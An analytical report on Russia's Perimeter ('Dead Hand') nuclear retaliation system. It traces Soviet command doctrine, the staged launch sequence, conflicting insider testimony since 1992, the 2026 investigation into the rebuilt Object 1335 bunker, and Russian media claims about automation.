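# Russia's Perimeter ("Dead Hand") nuclear retaliation system: what is publicly known and how analysts read it

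## How the Soviet Union planned to retaliate if its leaders were killed first

The Soviet Union built the Perimeter communication system to get a nuclear launch order to surviving missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Work on it began in the 1970s, by most accounts it went on duty in January 1985, and Russia still keeps it in service. Its best-known components are command missiles, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast the order as they fly. Western writers usually call the system the Dead Hand. They broadly agree on how an order would travel through it, but disagree about whether officers in a bunker or a machine would decide to fire once the leaders were dead.

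The names Perimeter and Dead Hand are sometimes confused. Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, uses Perimeter only for a communication system, one of many that can deliver a launch order (*Is the Dead Hand back?*, 2026). He uses Dead Hand for the general Soviet approach to nuclear command, including its backup command posts and its rules for retaliating without the leadership. He has been correcting the mix-up for about twenty years. He told a reader under a 2006 post on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that Perimeter was "just a communication system" for use when land lines and other links are gone. The distinction matters because relaying a launch order, even automatically, is different from deciding to launch.

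### Why the plan was to wait

For most of the 1960s the Soviet Union had little planning for how to use its missiles under attack. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, commanders assumed that a crisis would leave them time to raise readiness, send out orders and, if necessary, delegate the authority to launch. A dispute between rival design bureaus, nicknamed the "small civil war", forced closer study of the problem because the bureaus wanted to build different missiles, each suited to a different way of fighting. A government commission recommended retaliation after ride-out, which meant absorbing the attack and then firing back with whatever survived. This required hardened silos, missiles with several warheads each, and a command system that could still work after nuclear weapons had hit it.

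Soviet planners considered and rejected the alternative, launch on warning, which means firing on radar and satellite data before any warhead has landed. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy the whole Soviet force in its silos, so planners could expect a good part of it to survive and retaliate, provided someone could get an order through. According to one Soviet document that Podvig cites, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

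Geography was the other reason. The United States had radars far forward of its own territory and satellites that watched for launches. Soviet radars stood on Soviet soil and detected incoming warheads too late to give the leadership even several minutes to decide. The Soviet Union began developing its own warning satellites in the early 1970s. They could provide a second, independent sign of an attack, but leaders who wanted both signs before acting still had to wait for the radars.

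Russian has three terms for responding to a nuclear attack, while writers in English often use only two. Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission since the 1960s, explained them in handwritten notes on a copy of a book that Podvig edited, and Podvig later published the notes on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). *Vstrechnyy udar* corresponds to launch on warning. *Otvetnyy udar* is retaliation after riding out the attack, which Khromov called the primary option, partly because it gave more time to decide. *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, or launch from under attack, means launching missiles after some warheads have exploded but while others are still on their way. The Soviet Union worked towards this third option only from the early 1980s, at great expense, by hardening missiles to fly through nuclear explosions. Even with this option, by Khromov's account,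 the launch order could be given only after the first detonations on the attacked country's territory.

It is less certain whether Russia still holds to this. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Vladimir Dvorkin (2015) urged the Russian and American presidents to abandon launch on warning and stop exercising their forces for it, advice that makes little sense unless both countries had the option. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data that ballistic missiles were flying towards it or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to a massed launch of air and space weapons. Podvig accepts that the wording allows launch on warning, but suspects it may be meant to keep an attacker guessing, since the radars have not moved and the old reasons for waiting still apply.

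A force that plans to fire second needs somebody left alive to give the order. The Soviet Union had always kept its nuclear weapons under central control, so an attack that killed a few people in Moscow and cut their communications could have left many intact missiles with nobody able to fire them. Soviet planners feared this kind of attack, called a decapitating strike. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, adds a political reason for the fear, taken from the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis: the rulers of such a hierarchical state had always expected everything beneath them to collapse once they were gone.

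The designers therefore had to make it possible to launch missiles without the leaders, but almost impossible to launch them without permission. Khromov told Podvig in 2002 that the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as probable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. To meet both requirements, they split the leaders' authority into stages, so that the leaders could hand over part of it early and keep the rest for as long as they lived.

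### One attack, from alarm to launch

The sequence below follows Podvig's 2025 paper, which draws on Khromov and on *C3: Nuclear Command, Control, Cooperation* (2003) by Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control. The account relies mostly on insiders' recollections, and Podvig inferred some of the links in the sequence. It assumes that a large American attack is on its way and that its first warheads will hit Moscow.

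1. Satellites and radars detect the missiles. Computers turn the signals into an alarm and grade it, for example as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". Officers of the early-warning army, and perhaps of the air defence forces above it, then judge whether the alarm is real. Podvig thinks that the gravest alarms may travel up to the General Staff automatically, with the officers' judgement following behind. Machines act first here, and people check them.

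2. A duty officer at the General Staff's command centre calls the leaders together over a secure network named Kavkaz. This is a human step. The call probably has to include the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, though there is no reliable information about who must take part. Podvig considers it almost certain that the General Secretary, the party leader at the head of the Soviet state, could not order a launch alone.

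3. If they agree, the leaders send the preliminary command from their terminals, the "nuclear suitcases" called Cheget. People act again, but nothing launches. In peacetime the combat systems are physically incapable of executing a launch order. The preliminary command makes it possible to transmit one, and it authorises at least one reserve command post to issue the order itself under certain conditions. (Yarynich divided this step into a "permission" and a "direct command", so the terms do not match from one author to the next.)

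4. Everybody waits for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Detecting them is presumably a job for instruments. If the leaders are still alive when the confirmation arrives, the decision is theirs, and they may decide against firing. They might have let a single missile pass, or even a single detonation, on the assumption that it was an accident.

5. In this case Moscow is gone and no order comes. A reserve command post, a protected backup centre, now has to establish that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. The system has several reserve posts, some of them airborne; the best known is Object 1335, inside a mountain in the Urals. By Khodorkovsky's account officers monitor the situation there. How much of the checking their equipment does for them is unclear.

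6. The reserve post issues the launch order. This is the step in dispute. Russian writers distinguish an automated mode, in which a person gives this final order, from an automatic mode, in which the order goes out as soon as the conditions hold, with no fresh human decision. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the Soviet system never ran in automatic mode. He also writes that nobody outside knows how much autonomy the post's operators had, and former insiders have contradicted one another on the point since the early 1990s.

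7. Command missiles take off and broadcast the order while flying over the country. The signal goes directly to individual silos and bypasses every headquarters in between. From here on machines do the work.

8. The silo-based missiles that have survived launch on receiving the signal, without their crews going through the launch procedures. Later versions of Perimeter also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers, whose crews presumably still have to act on what they receive.

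Much of Perimeter's reputation as a doomsday machine comes from the end of this list, where missiles launch with no crew at the controls. Crewless launch carries out an order that has already been given, and it would work the same way whether a general or a circuit had given it. Even in automatic mode, the leaders would still have to send the preliminary command, without which the reserve post would have no authority to act.

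### The same sequence with a false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. The computers classified this as a missile attack and automatically passed on the alarm, which seems to have reached the General Staff's central command post. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, found nothing on the visual display to confirm it, and he reasoned that a real American attack would involve more than a few missiles. He reported the alarm as false, and an investigation reportedly traced it to software that had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

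Podvig thinks the danger is somewhat exaggerated in popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Even if Petrov had confirmed the attack and everybody above him had believed it, the most they could have done was send the preliminary command. The command posts would then have waited for explosions before launching, and there would have been no explosions to detect.

Podvig applies the same reasoning to January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. President Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his Cheget terminal. Podvig doubts this, and notes that in any case no account has the leaders sending the preliminary command. In January 1978, a false alarm reached the General Staff after the commander of a radar site in the Far East, showing a visiting party official how the system worked, ran a training programme on the combat computer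 without telling his superiors. The programme simulated a Chinese missile attack, and the early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact.

How strictly the sequence had to wait for explosions depended on who was still alive. Nobody could skip the preliminary command. When a reader asked whether an impatient General Secretary could have launched at once without it, Podvig replied on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that everyone "would have to go through the same motions". The wait for explosions seems to have been more a rule than a technical barrier. Khromov's notes list explosions as a condition of any order, but Podvig writes in his 2025 paper that the system technically allowed a launch on early-warning data alone. Living leaders who had sent the preliminary command could apparently have broken their own rule. For a reserve post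 acting without them, explosions were one of the conditions of its authority.

The protection also weakens if the leaders send the preliminary command early. Podvig supposes that switching to automatic mode would have meant sending it at the start of a crisis, before any alarm, and telling the adversary. After that, only the remaining conditions would prevent a launch. At a reserve post, an accidental nuclear explosion combined with a communications breakdown could look much like an attack, and an automatic system would have no officer to question the evidence.

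### The command missiles

Details of the hardware appear mostly in unsigned articles that copy from one another and need to be read with care. One of them, *System "Perimeter"*, on the website Military Review, has a fuller chronology than most, but it gives the peak altitude of a 4,500-kilometre test flight as 4,000 metres, where the writer must have meant kilometres.

According to one account, the Soviet government commissioned the command missile in a decree of 30 August 1974, and the Yuzhnoye design bureau built it, under the index 15A11, by adapting an existing silo-based intercontinental missile, the MR-UR-100 UTTKh. It made its first successful flight on 26 December 1979, carrying a stand-in for the transmitter. In the most telling test, in November 1984, a 15A11 flew and broadcast a launch command, and an R-36M heavy missile at the Baikonur test site took off in response and hit its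 target area in Kamchatka. If that account is right, the last two steps of the sequence had worked together, with real missiles, shortly before the system went on duty.

Mobile versions followed, on launchers that an attacker would find harder to target than a fixed silo.

| Command missile | Built on | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|
| 15A11 | MR-UR-100 UTTKh, in silos | On duty January 1985; withdrawn June 1995 |
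| Gorn | Pioneer, a mobile intermediate-range missile | No firm date; an unconfirmed report places it with a regiment at Polotsk |
| Sirena | Topol, a mobile intercontinental missile | On duty December 1990, if it is the Topol-based version that the Military Review article calls Perimeter-RC |
| Sirena-M | Yars, the Topol's successor | Planned for delivery by 2025 |

The names Sirena and Sirena-M and the 2025 target come from Khodorkovsky. Most of the other dates come from the Military Review article, which is not always consistent. It gives the usual date of January 1985 for Perimeter's entry into service, but later refers to the system's introduction in 1983. It also says all work on the command missile was finished by March 1982, more than two years before the test with the R-36M. One paragraph says the modernised system of 1990 left service in June 1995 under the START I arms treaty,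 while another says the old 15A11 did. The second version is more likely, since Perimeter stayed in service and would have needed the newer missiles.

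## How the system became known, 1992 to 2009

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret until it collapsed in 1991. Almost everything outsiders learned about the system before 2009 came from retired officers, designers and party officials, who contradicted one another about the final step in a retaliatory launch.

The earliest detailed accounts of Perimeter come from interviews by the Pentagon contractor BDM for a study of Soviet nuclear strategy. Its researchers, led by John Hines, began interviewing former Soviet planners around 1989 and questioned some of them several times. BDM finished the study in 1995, but it was not public until 11 September 2009, when the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, posted it with a commentary by Burr and Savranskaya (2009), *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.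 For most of this period, people writing about Perimeter had not seen the interviews.

### Four insiders, two answers

Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin had been deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operates Russia's land-based missiles, and was responsible for its control systems. On 10 December 1992, Hines asked him about an American directive that, according to press accounts, envisaged striking the Soviet leadership early in a war. Korobushin replied that the directive would have been futile because a system called the Dead Hand would launch all the surviving missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone. According to notes of the conversation (the National Security Archive's *Document 27*), a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would set off the command missiles without anyone pushing a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake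 could trigger the system, Korobushin said that it was off and would be activated only during a crisis.

The interview took place in the office of Vitaly Katayev, who had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic arms and joined in the conversation. In June 1993 Katayev gave Hines his own, fuller account. He described two ways to fire a command missile. Living leaders could fire it themselves if they had too little time for the normal launch procedures. He used the name Dead Hand only for the second way, which began when a decision maker at the centre removed a block. Sensors linked to each command missile would then fire it when they registered the light, ground shock, radiation or change in air density of a nuclear strike. He expected all the decision makers to be dead by then. Hines asked whether "the missiles" were operational by 1981, and Katayev said they definitely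 were by the early 1980s. That answer does not establish that anyone had connected the sensors.

Colonel General Andrian Danilevich served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed the writing of its secret three-volume guide to strategy. Hines interviewed him four days after Korobushin and asked about the automatic system that others had described. In the transcript, the National Security Archive's *Document 25*, Danilevich agrees that the Soviet Union built command missiles, to be used once seismic readings had confirmed a massive hit. When Hines asked again about a machine that would retaliate after the leaders were dead, Danilevich said that planners had considered it and rejected it because it could start a nuclear war by accident. Hines taped this interview, so its wording is more reliable than that of the other three, which survive only as notes, though the transcriber could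 not make out a few words at the crucial point.

According to Hines's notes of September 1993 (National Security Archive, *Document 24*), Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger, but that it "was never realized". Surikov had been deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute for sixteen years. His director and the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry approved the trigger, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin. Korobushin had told Hines in December 1992 that the system existed.

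| Witness | Position | What would fire the command missiles | Was the automatic trigger in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Rocket forces, control systems | Sensors, once the system is on | Yes, but off until a crisis |
| Katayev | Central Committee adviser | Living leaders, or sensors once a leader has removed the block | Described as part of the system |
| Danilevich | General Staff, strategy | An unspecified mechanism, after a confirmed hit | No, rejected as too dangerous |
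| Surikov | Missile institute, designer of the trigger | Sensors, in his design | No, Akhromeev rejected it |

Counting the witnesses as two against two overstates the case for an automatic trigger. Katayev had heard Korobushin's account six months before he gave his own, so he was not an independent witness. BDM tried to prevent this problem by questioning people away from their colleagues, but could not always do so. Korobushin had a motive to make the system sound as certain as possible, because he was telling an American that a plan to kill the Soviet leadership would have failed. Surikov might have been expected to boast that his design had gone into service, but he said it had not.

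Yurii Kirshin, another retired general, told Hines that Korobushin knew the technology well but that the General Staff had not shared its most sensitive scenarios with the rocket forces. Kirshin rated Danilevich among the best-informed men in the Soviet armed forces on strategy. This makes Danilevich's account somewhat more credible, but Kirshin had introduced Danilevich to Hines, and Korobushin was arguably better placed to know about the hardware. None of the four doubted that the command missiles existed, and both men who described a working trigger said that somebody would first have to switch it on.

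### Blair's article and the test of November 1984

The public learned of the system from Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution fellow and former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles. In a New York Times article of 8 October, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (listed in some bibliographies as "Russia's Doomsday Machine"), Blair (1993) described a system that could launch thousands of warheads after an attack had killed the top commanders. He had interviewed unnamed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had confirmed key details.

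Blair's article centers on a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. By Blair's account, the exercise began in a simulated war room in Leningrad, where the General Staff sent what he called a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the codes that kept lower headquarters from launching on their own, and it allowed the station to order a launch without further help from the General Staff. The station sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The missile, a converted SS-20 (the NATO name for the Pioneer), flew within radio range of heavy SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One of the SS-18s then launched toward the test range in Kamchatka.

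This must be the test described in the Military Review article, although the article identifies the command missile as a different rocket, the 15A11. Neither account gives enough evidence to determine which rocket was used.

In a real crisis, Blair wrote, the first message would probably go from the General Staff's underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker 40 miles to the south, at Chekhov. Electronic devices there would register a break in communications with the General Staff and detect nuclear explosions nearby. They would then form a launch order, with unlock codes, and send it through a buried low-frequency antenna to command missiles as far as 600 miles away. These would launch automatically and broadcast the order to the missile fields during a flight of about 30 minutes. Blair thought that even the truck-mounted missiles would fire without their crews.

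He said a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated", but he did not explain what the procedures were. A person would have had the final decision if a team member had to turn a key before the order could go out and was free to refuse, but not if the team only kept the equipment running. Some readers took the article as proof of a fully automatic system, which overlooks the team, and others took it as proof of human control, which reads a great deal into the word "procedures".

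The 1984 test does not help determine whether a person or a machine in the radio station released the order. Americans watching from outside could see two missiles fly and time the gap between them, but they could not see what happened inside the station.

The Independent reported the next day that some other specialists thought Blair's account unlikely, though not impossible. Blair did not regard the Soviet arrangement as unique. He pointed out that American commanders had long held advance authority, known as pre-delegation, to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

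### Yarynich, Blair's source and critic

One of the Russians behind Blair's article was Valery Yarynich, the colonel whose later book is the source for much of this report's account of the launch sequence. He spent his career working on the communications that would carry a nuclear order. According to David Hoffman's obituary of him in West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich served in the first Soviet division of intercontinental missiles and was on duty during the Cuban missile crisis. In November 1983 he spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel inside a mountain in the Urals, testing whether a radio signal could get through the rock. The signal got through, and the command post that work crews were blasting out around him became Object 1335. The following year his superiors assigned him to fix Perimeter, which was then a troubled project. After the system went on duty, he moved to a General Staff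 research centre, where he modelled how command systems would hold up in a nuclear war.

In the early 1990s Yarynich cautiously passed key details to Blair. He then answered Blair's article in the same newspaper with "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". At least one bibliography dates the reply to 1 February 1993, eight months before the article it answered, so the year must be 1994. Yarynich later said the safety catch was a handful of duty officers in a deeply buried concrete sphere, who would decide whether to launch. He had visited such bunkers in the early 1980s. In 2003 the Center for Defense Information, which Blair then ran, published Yarynich's book *C3* in Washington.

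Blair's own description changed too. In the Washington Post of 25 May 2003, he wrote of a communications network designed to ensure "semi-automatic" retaliation. Ron Rosenbaum quoted the phrase in Slate in 2007, so it is sometimes dated to that year. As Rosenbaum summarised the article, a system that detected a nuclear explosion and received nothing from Moscow would give one person inside the Urals mountain the authority and the means to launch. "Semi-automatic" means only that some step needs a person. The important change is that this person had the authority to launch, whereas the team described in 1993 had procedures to follow. Yarynich is the most likely reason for the change, though Blair had also received diagrams and notes on the Urals bunkers from senior officers of the American Strategic Air Command.

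Confusion persisted despite the new wording. Burr and Savranskaya cite the same 2003 article for the view that the system entered service with an automatic trigger. Podvig made a different criticism, that Blair had confused crewless launch with automatic retaliation.

### The Belyakov memorandum

In 2006 Podvig published an internal Central Committee document from 1985, a rarer kind of evidence than recollection. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department that oversaw the defence industry, reviewed ways to make the strategic forces more effective. He complained, among other things, that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would activate in a crisis. He added in brackets that the adversary should be notified, since a deterrent works only if the adversary knows about it. Yarynich, who opposed much else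 about the system, agreed on this point and told Hoffman that keeping the Dead Hand secret was utter stupidity.

Belyakov wrote in 1985, the year Perimeter went on duty, and was in a position to know what the defence industry had delivered. He treated full automation as an idea that others were neglecting, so he did not think Perimeter was fully automatic. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the account of Katayev, who described the sensor trigger as part of the system and had been an adviser in what appears to be the same department until 1985. It fits Surikov's account better. Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, so he could have rejected the trigger shortly before Belyakov complained. But the published passage does not name the proposal, and the match with Surikov's design is a guess.

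The memorandum does not cover events after 1985, so Podvig's conclusion that the Soviet Union never built the automatic system needs other evidence for the later years. Belyakov also does not explain how a reserve command post worked or how much freedom its officers had. His complaint does show that full automation had a powerful advocate inside the Soviet government, who wanted it as policy and was prepared to announce it.

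### Two accounts from September 2009

The BDM interviews appeared in the same month as Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* and a long article in Wired. A KPBS interview (2009) introduced the system as something few people had known about until recently, although Blair had described it in the New York Times sixteen years earlier.

Hoffman, a journalist at the Washington Post, traced the project to the late 1970s. He told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders came to fear a decapitation strike during the dispute over medium-range missiles in Europe. In his book, the designers consider a fully automatic system, in which computers alone would order retaliation, but drop it. In the version they build, three duty officers sit in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground. They can launch the command missiles once the leadership has given advance permission and the other conditions are met. This account is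 the clearest statement of the human-gated reading, in which a person must make the final decision.

The Wired article, Thompson (2009), *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, opens by promising a real doomsday device with an automatic response, but the system it goes on to describe hands launch authority to a person. Nicholas Thompson set out four steps in a passage that the blog Isegoria reprinted. First, somebody had to turn the system on. It would then look for signs that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil. If it found them, it would check whether any communication link to the General Staff's war room survived. If none did, it would immediately transfer launch authority to whoever was on duty in the bunker, perhaps a minister sent there during the crisis or a junior officer of 25.

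The third condition in the article includes a timer of between 15 minutes and an hour, which applied only while a link to the General Staff was still working. If that time passed with no further sign of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that people who could order a counterattack were still alive. Readers can easily mistake this timer for a countdown to launch.

In this account, the system automatically detects that the leadership is gone, but an officer in the bunker decides whether to launch. It is unclear how much choice the officer would really have, given a checklist and years of training in following checklists. Thompson raised this with Yarynich and asked what he would do if he were alone there. "I cannot say if I would push the button," Yarynich replied. He added that it might no longer be a button but a key or some other secure switch, and he was not absolutely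 sure which.

The historian P. D. Smith had already written about Perimeter in a book on doomsday weapons. In *the dead hand*, Smith (2009) wrote that the newly released BDM interview transcripts raised the possibility that the system needed no human control at all. Korobushin's remark about the button supports that reading, but Surikov's account of Korobushin's part in the rejection is the best reason to doubt it.

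### How much rests on one man

Yarynich supplied details to Blair, replied to him in print, wrote *C3*, talked to Hoffman during the years Hoffman worked on his book, and met Thompson in March 2009. Podvig's 2025 paper also draws on *C3*. These accounts agree that officers in a bunker would make the final decision, but that agreement is based largely on one well-placed witness.

Blair and Thompson did have other sources. Blair had his unnamed designers and operators as well as the American officials. Thompson spoke to a second Soviet insider, Zheleznyakov, who agreed with Yarynich that Perimeter was never meant as a traditional doomsday machine. ABC News (2009) reported that Thompson had also used Defense Department documents. It is hard to tell from the published articles which of these people, if any, confirmed what happens inside the bunker.

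The claim that the Soviet Union turned down a fully automatic system is better supported. Danilevich and Surikov told Hines this before Blair or Yarynich had published on the subject, and Belyakov's complaint is consistent with their accounts. The evidence for the officers in the concrete sphere is weaker. None of the four men in the BDM interviews mentioned the officers when asked about the Dead Hand, and the most detailed testimony about them came from Yarynich, who had seen the bunkers a quarter of a century before he spoke to Thompson.

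## Official confirmation and the rebuilt command bunker, 2011 to 2026

In December 2011, Sergei Karakayev, then head of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed that Perimeter existed. For the previous two decades, the testimony had come from retired insiders. Karakayev told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda, "Yes, the Perimeter system exists today. It is on combat duty." Combat duty is the Russian term for standing readiness. He added that if a launch signal could not reach some of the launchers, the order could come from Perimeter's missiles instead. *A Retaliatory Strike*, an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, the Parliamentary Gazette (2026), treats the interview as official recognition of the system.

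That fits Podvig's narrow definition of Perimeter as a way of delivering an order. Karakayev did not explain who would give the order if the leaders were dead.

He also provided indirect evidence that the command missiles stayed in service. In 2016 he said he had no plans to reduce the number of missile divisions, then twelve. Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2016), pointed out that only eleven had combat missiles. The twelfth, at Yurya, operated the Sirena command missiles.

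In its 2017 public report *Russia Military Power*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency described Perimeter as a way to ensure that a retaliatory launch could still be ordered while Russia was under nuclear attack. The agency did not specify whether a person or a machine would give the order.

Viktor Yesin, a retired colonel general and former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, was more pessimistic about the system. He spoke to the Russian military weekly Zvezda in November 2018, a few weeks after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Yesin said Perimeter was working and had even been improved. But it could launch only missiles that survived a first strike, and he feared that few would survive if the United States put medium-range missiles in Europe. In that case, he said,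 Russia might have to plan on striking first. He too left open who would give the launch order.

The best-known recent mention came in July 2025, when Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and by then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was trading insults with Trump online. He advised Trump to remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be, while mockingly calling it nonexistent. On 1 August Trump called Medvedev's statements highly provocative and said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions". He did not say whether they carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered. Medvedev's post was a threat with no technical content. It is evidence that the system's reputation is useful to Russian politicians, but poor evidence of anything else about the system.

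### The purchases for Object 1335

In late September 2026 the Sunday Times, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch and the Russian investigative group Dossier Center published a joint investigation into Object 1335, the reserve command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen. An essay on Perimeter that appeared the same weekend is not an independent check on the investigation's findings, because its author, the exiled businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, founded the Dossier Center.

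The evidence came mainly from Russia's purchasing records. According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), its reporters spent many months of 2024 copying more than two million documents from a public database of military procurement. The Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, and the reporters got around the restrictions with scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Most of the documents concern other parts of the Russian military. The findings about Object 1335 come from thousands of orders and from blueprints. The reporters also interviewed former soldiers from the base and a Russian major general.

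According to Danwatch, the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site between 2018 and 2024, along with enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers and enough cement for a high-rise of 30 to 40 storeys. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) gives more exact figures from the same investigation, including about 20,000 metric tons of steel. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021, and in 2020 alone contractors used 361.4 kilometres of cable, 5,429 light fixtures, 30 transformers and 160 ventilation units. The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart in a straight line. Satellite images show a new road and large heaps of rock dug from the mountain.

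The Dossier Center also found a photograph of a poster on the history of military unit 20003, which operates the site. Podvig published the Russian text with a machine translation. The poster dates the first proposals for a command post of "absolute" protection to between 1975 and 1980, when engineers first showed that deeply buried antennas could work. In February 1981 the Military-Industrial Commission ordered technical proposals for a backup central command post for the Strategic Rocket Forces, under the name Grot. Surveyors measured how well the rock conducted electricity and found it had a "unique" transparency to radio waves. Construction began in 1982 and, according to the poster, continues to the present day.

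The poster supports Yarynich's account, which much of the earlier story depends on. It records construction and an interest in radio-transparent rock at a place and time that fit his story of testing radio signals in a Urals tunnel in 1983. It is not evidence for or against his more important claim, that officers in such a bunker would decide whether to launch.

### What the building records can show

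The purchases are strong evidence that Russia spent years and a great deal of money on the site. They included earthquake-resistant air conditioning and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination, which suggests that the site is meant to keep people and equipment working after nuclear explosions nearby.

They are much weaker evidence about how anyone would decide to launch. The difference between an officer and a circuit giving the final order might be a few components or some lines of software, and the bunker would need the same steel and cable either way. More than five thousand lights imply that people work inside the mountain, but those people could be there to maintain the machinery. Blair left the same ambiguity in 1993 when he wrote of a team carrying out "mechanical procedures".

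Even the investigators' link between the bunker and Perimeter depends partly on articles by Russian officers, according to The Insider. In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. In 2025 a Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023, after years of trial operation.

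### Reactivated, or never switched off?

Danwatch wrote that military analysts had for decades believed Object 1335 to be dormant, and its headline said Russia had "reactivated" a doomsday system. Podvig answered within days that Russia had never deactivated the Dead Hand and so could not reactivate it. He accepts that Russia recently completed a significant upgrade of the site, which probably expanded its capabilities. He sees no sign that the site's function changed, and he considers a command system that can survive an attack a normal part of having nuclear forces. He praised the Dossier Center's story, which quotes him, as the most detailed of the three and the only one to avoid the "reactivation" framing.

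The experts Danwatch consulted were closer to Podvig's view than the headline suggests. Marina Yesina relayed their comments in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (*Russia Has Modernised Its Perimeter Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System*, 2026). Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, said the site holds Perimeter's control system and that Perimeter appeared to be going through a large-scale modernisation. He thought Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at Norway's military academy, said the Russians were protecting the site against every kind of attack and mentioned the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

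Podvig disagrees with them mainly about motive, and the dates somewhat support his view. The purchases that Danwatch documented came before the United States dropped its largest bunker-busting bombs on Iran in June 2025, so those strikes cannot have prompted them, though Russian planners had known about such weapons for years. Khalin was working on an upgrade from the mid-2000s. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2011) reported Karakayev's announcement that year that a fourth generation of command-and-control equipment would begin to arrive in 2012, replacing a third generation completed only in 2008. Karakayev did not mention Perimeter, but a force that renews its command equipment this regularly would probably have rebuilt an ageing bunker anyway. None of this rules out a long-standing fear of decapitation, which was the original reason for building Object 1335.

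The claim that Perimeter was "never switched off" is better supported for some parts of the system than for others. Karakayev's 2011 statement and the division at Yurya support it for the command missiles. For the bunker, Podvig relies on the poster, which he says leaves no doubt that the bunker had been operating for some time. The best evidence against this is Andreyev's date of 2023 for the bunker going on combat duty, since it was presumably not on full combat duty just before then. But he also wrote of years of trial operation, which suggests the site was not dormant. The simplest explanation is that new equipment entered service in 2023 in a bunker that had been working, at some level, all along.

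### The Russian press response

Russian state media picked up the story immediately and gave incompatible accounts of how the system works. In Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Marina Yesina wrote that an autonomous control system based on artificial intelligence decides whether to fire the command missiles, after processing data from early-warning radars and from seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. She gave no source for this. She also described a timer mode, in which the leaders activate Perimeter when they learn of an enemy launch and it acts unless somebody turns it off in time. Her article ends by quoting one of the system's developers, "Vladimir Yarynin", evidently meaning Valery Yarynich.

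The tabloid Life.ru went further in *Doomsday Automation* (2026), promising in the headline to explain how the Dead Hand's neural network would send NATO back to the Stone Age. One of the article's subheadings describes the machine striking without an order.

Two weeks later the Parliamentary Gazette published nearly the opposite account. It reprinted the description from Thompson's 2009 Wired article, in which the system gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker, but presented the passage as an interview that Yarynich gave in 2006 to a magazine called "Weird".

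The commentators on state television's news site were vaguer. Belkin (2026), in *Expert Kazakov*, quoted the political philosopher Alexander Kazakov, who said that Perimeter runs around the clock and had never been off, and that its modernisation was "other news". Podvig holds the same position, but Kazakov offered no evidence for it. Later that day Tyulyubaeva (2026), in *Expert Khodarenok Explained the Purpose of Russia's Perimeter System*, quoted the military commentator Mikhail Khodarenok, who said that Perimeter would set the strategic nuclear forces in motion if the enemy had struck Russia and there was no contact with the leadership. His description could fit either an automatic system or one operated by officers in a bunker.

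Rossiyskaya Gazeta and the history magazine Rodina, in *Russia Has Modernised the Soviet Nuclear Circuit "Perimeter"* (2026), both attributed the news of the modernisation to the British and Danish journalists, so their articles are not official disclosures. Citing either as Russian confirmation would count Danwatch's reporting twice. The claim about artificial intelligence appears to be an embellishment. Khalin, the insider who has made the strongest recent claim about automation, wrote of an automatic mode, which needs only a fixed set of conditions and a switch.

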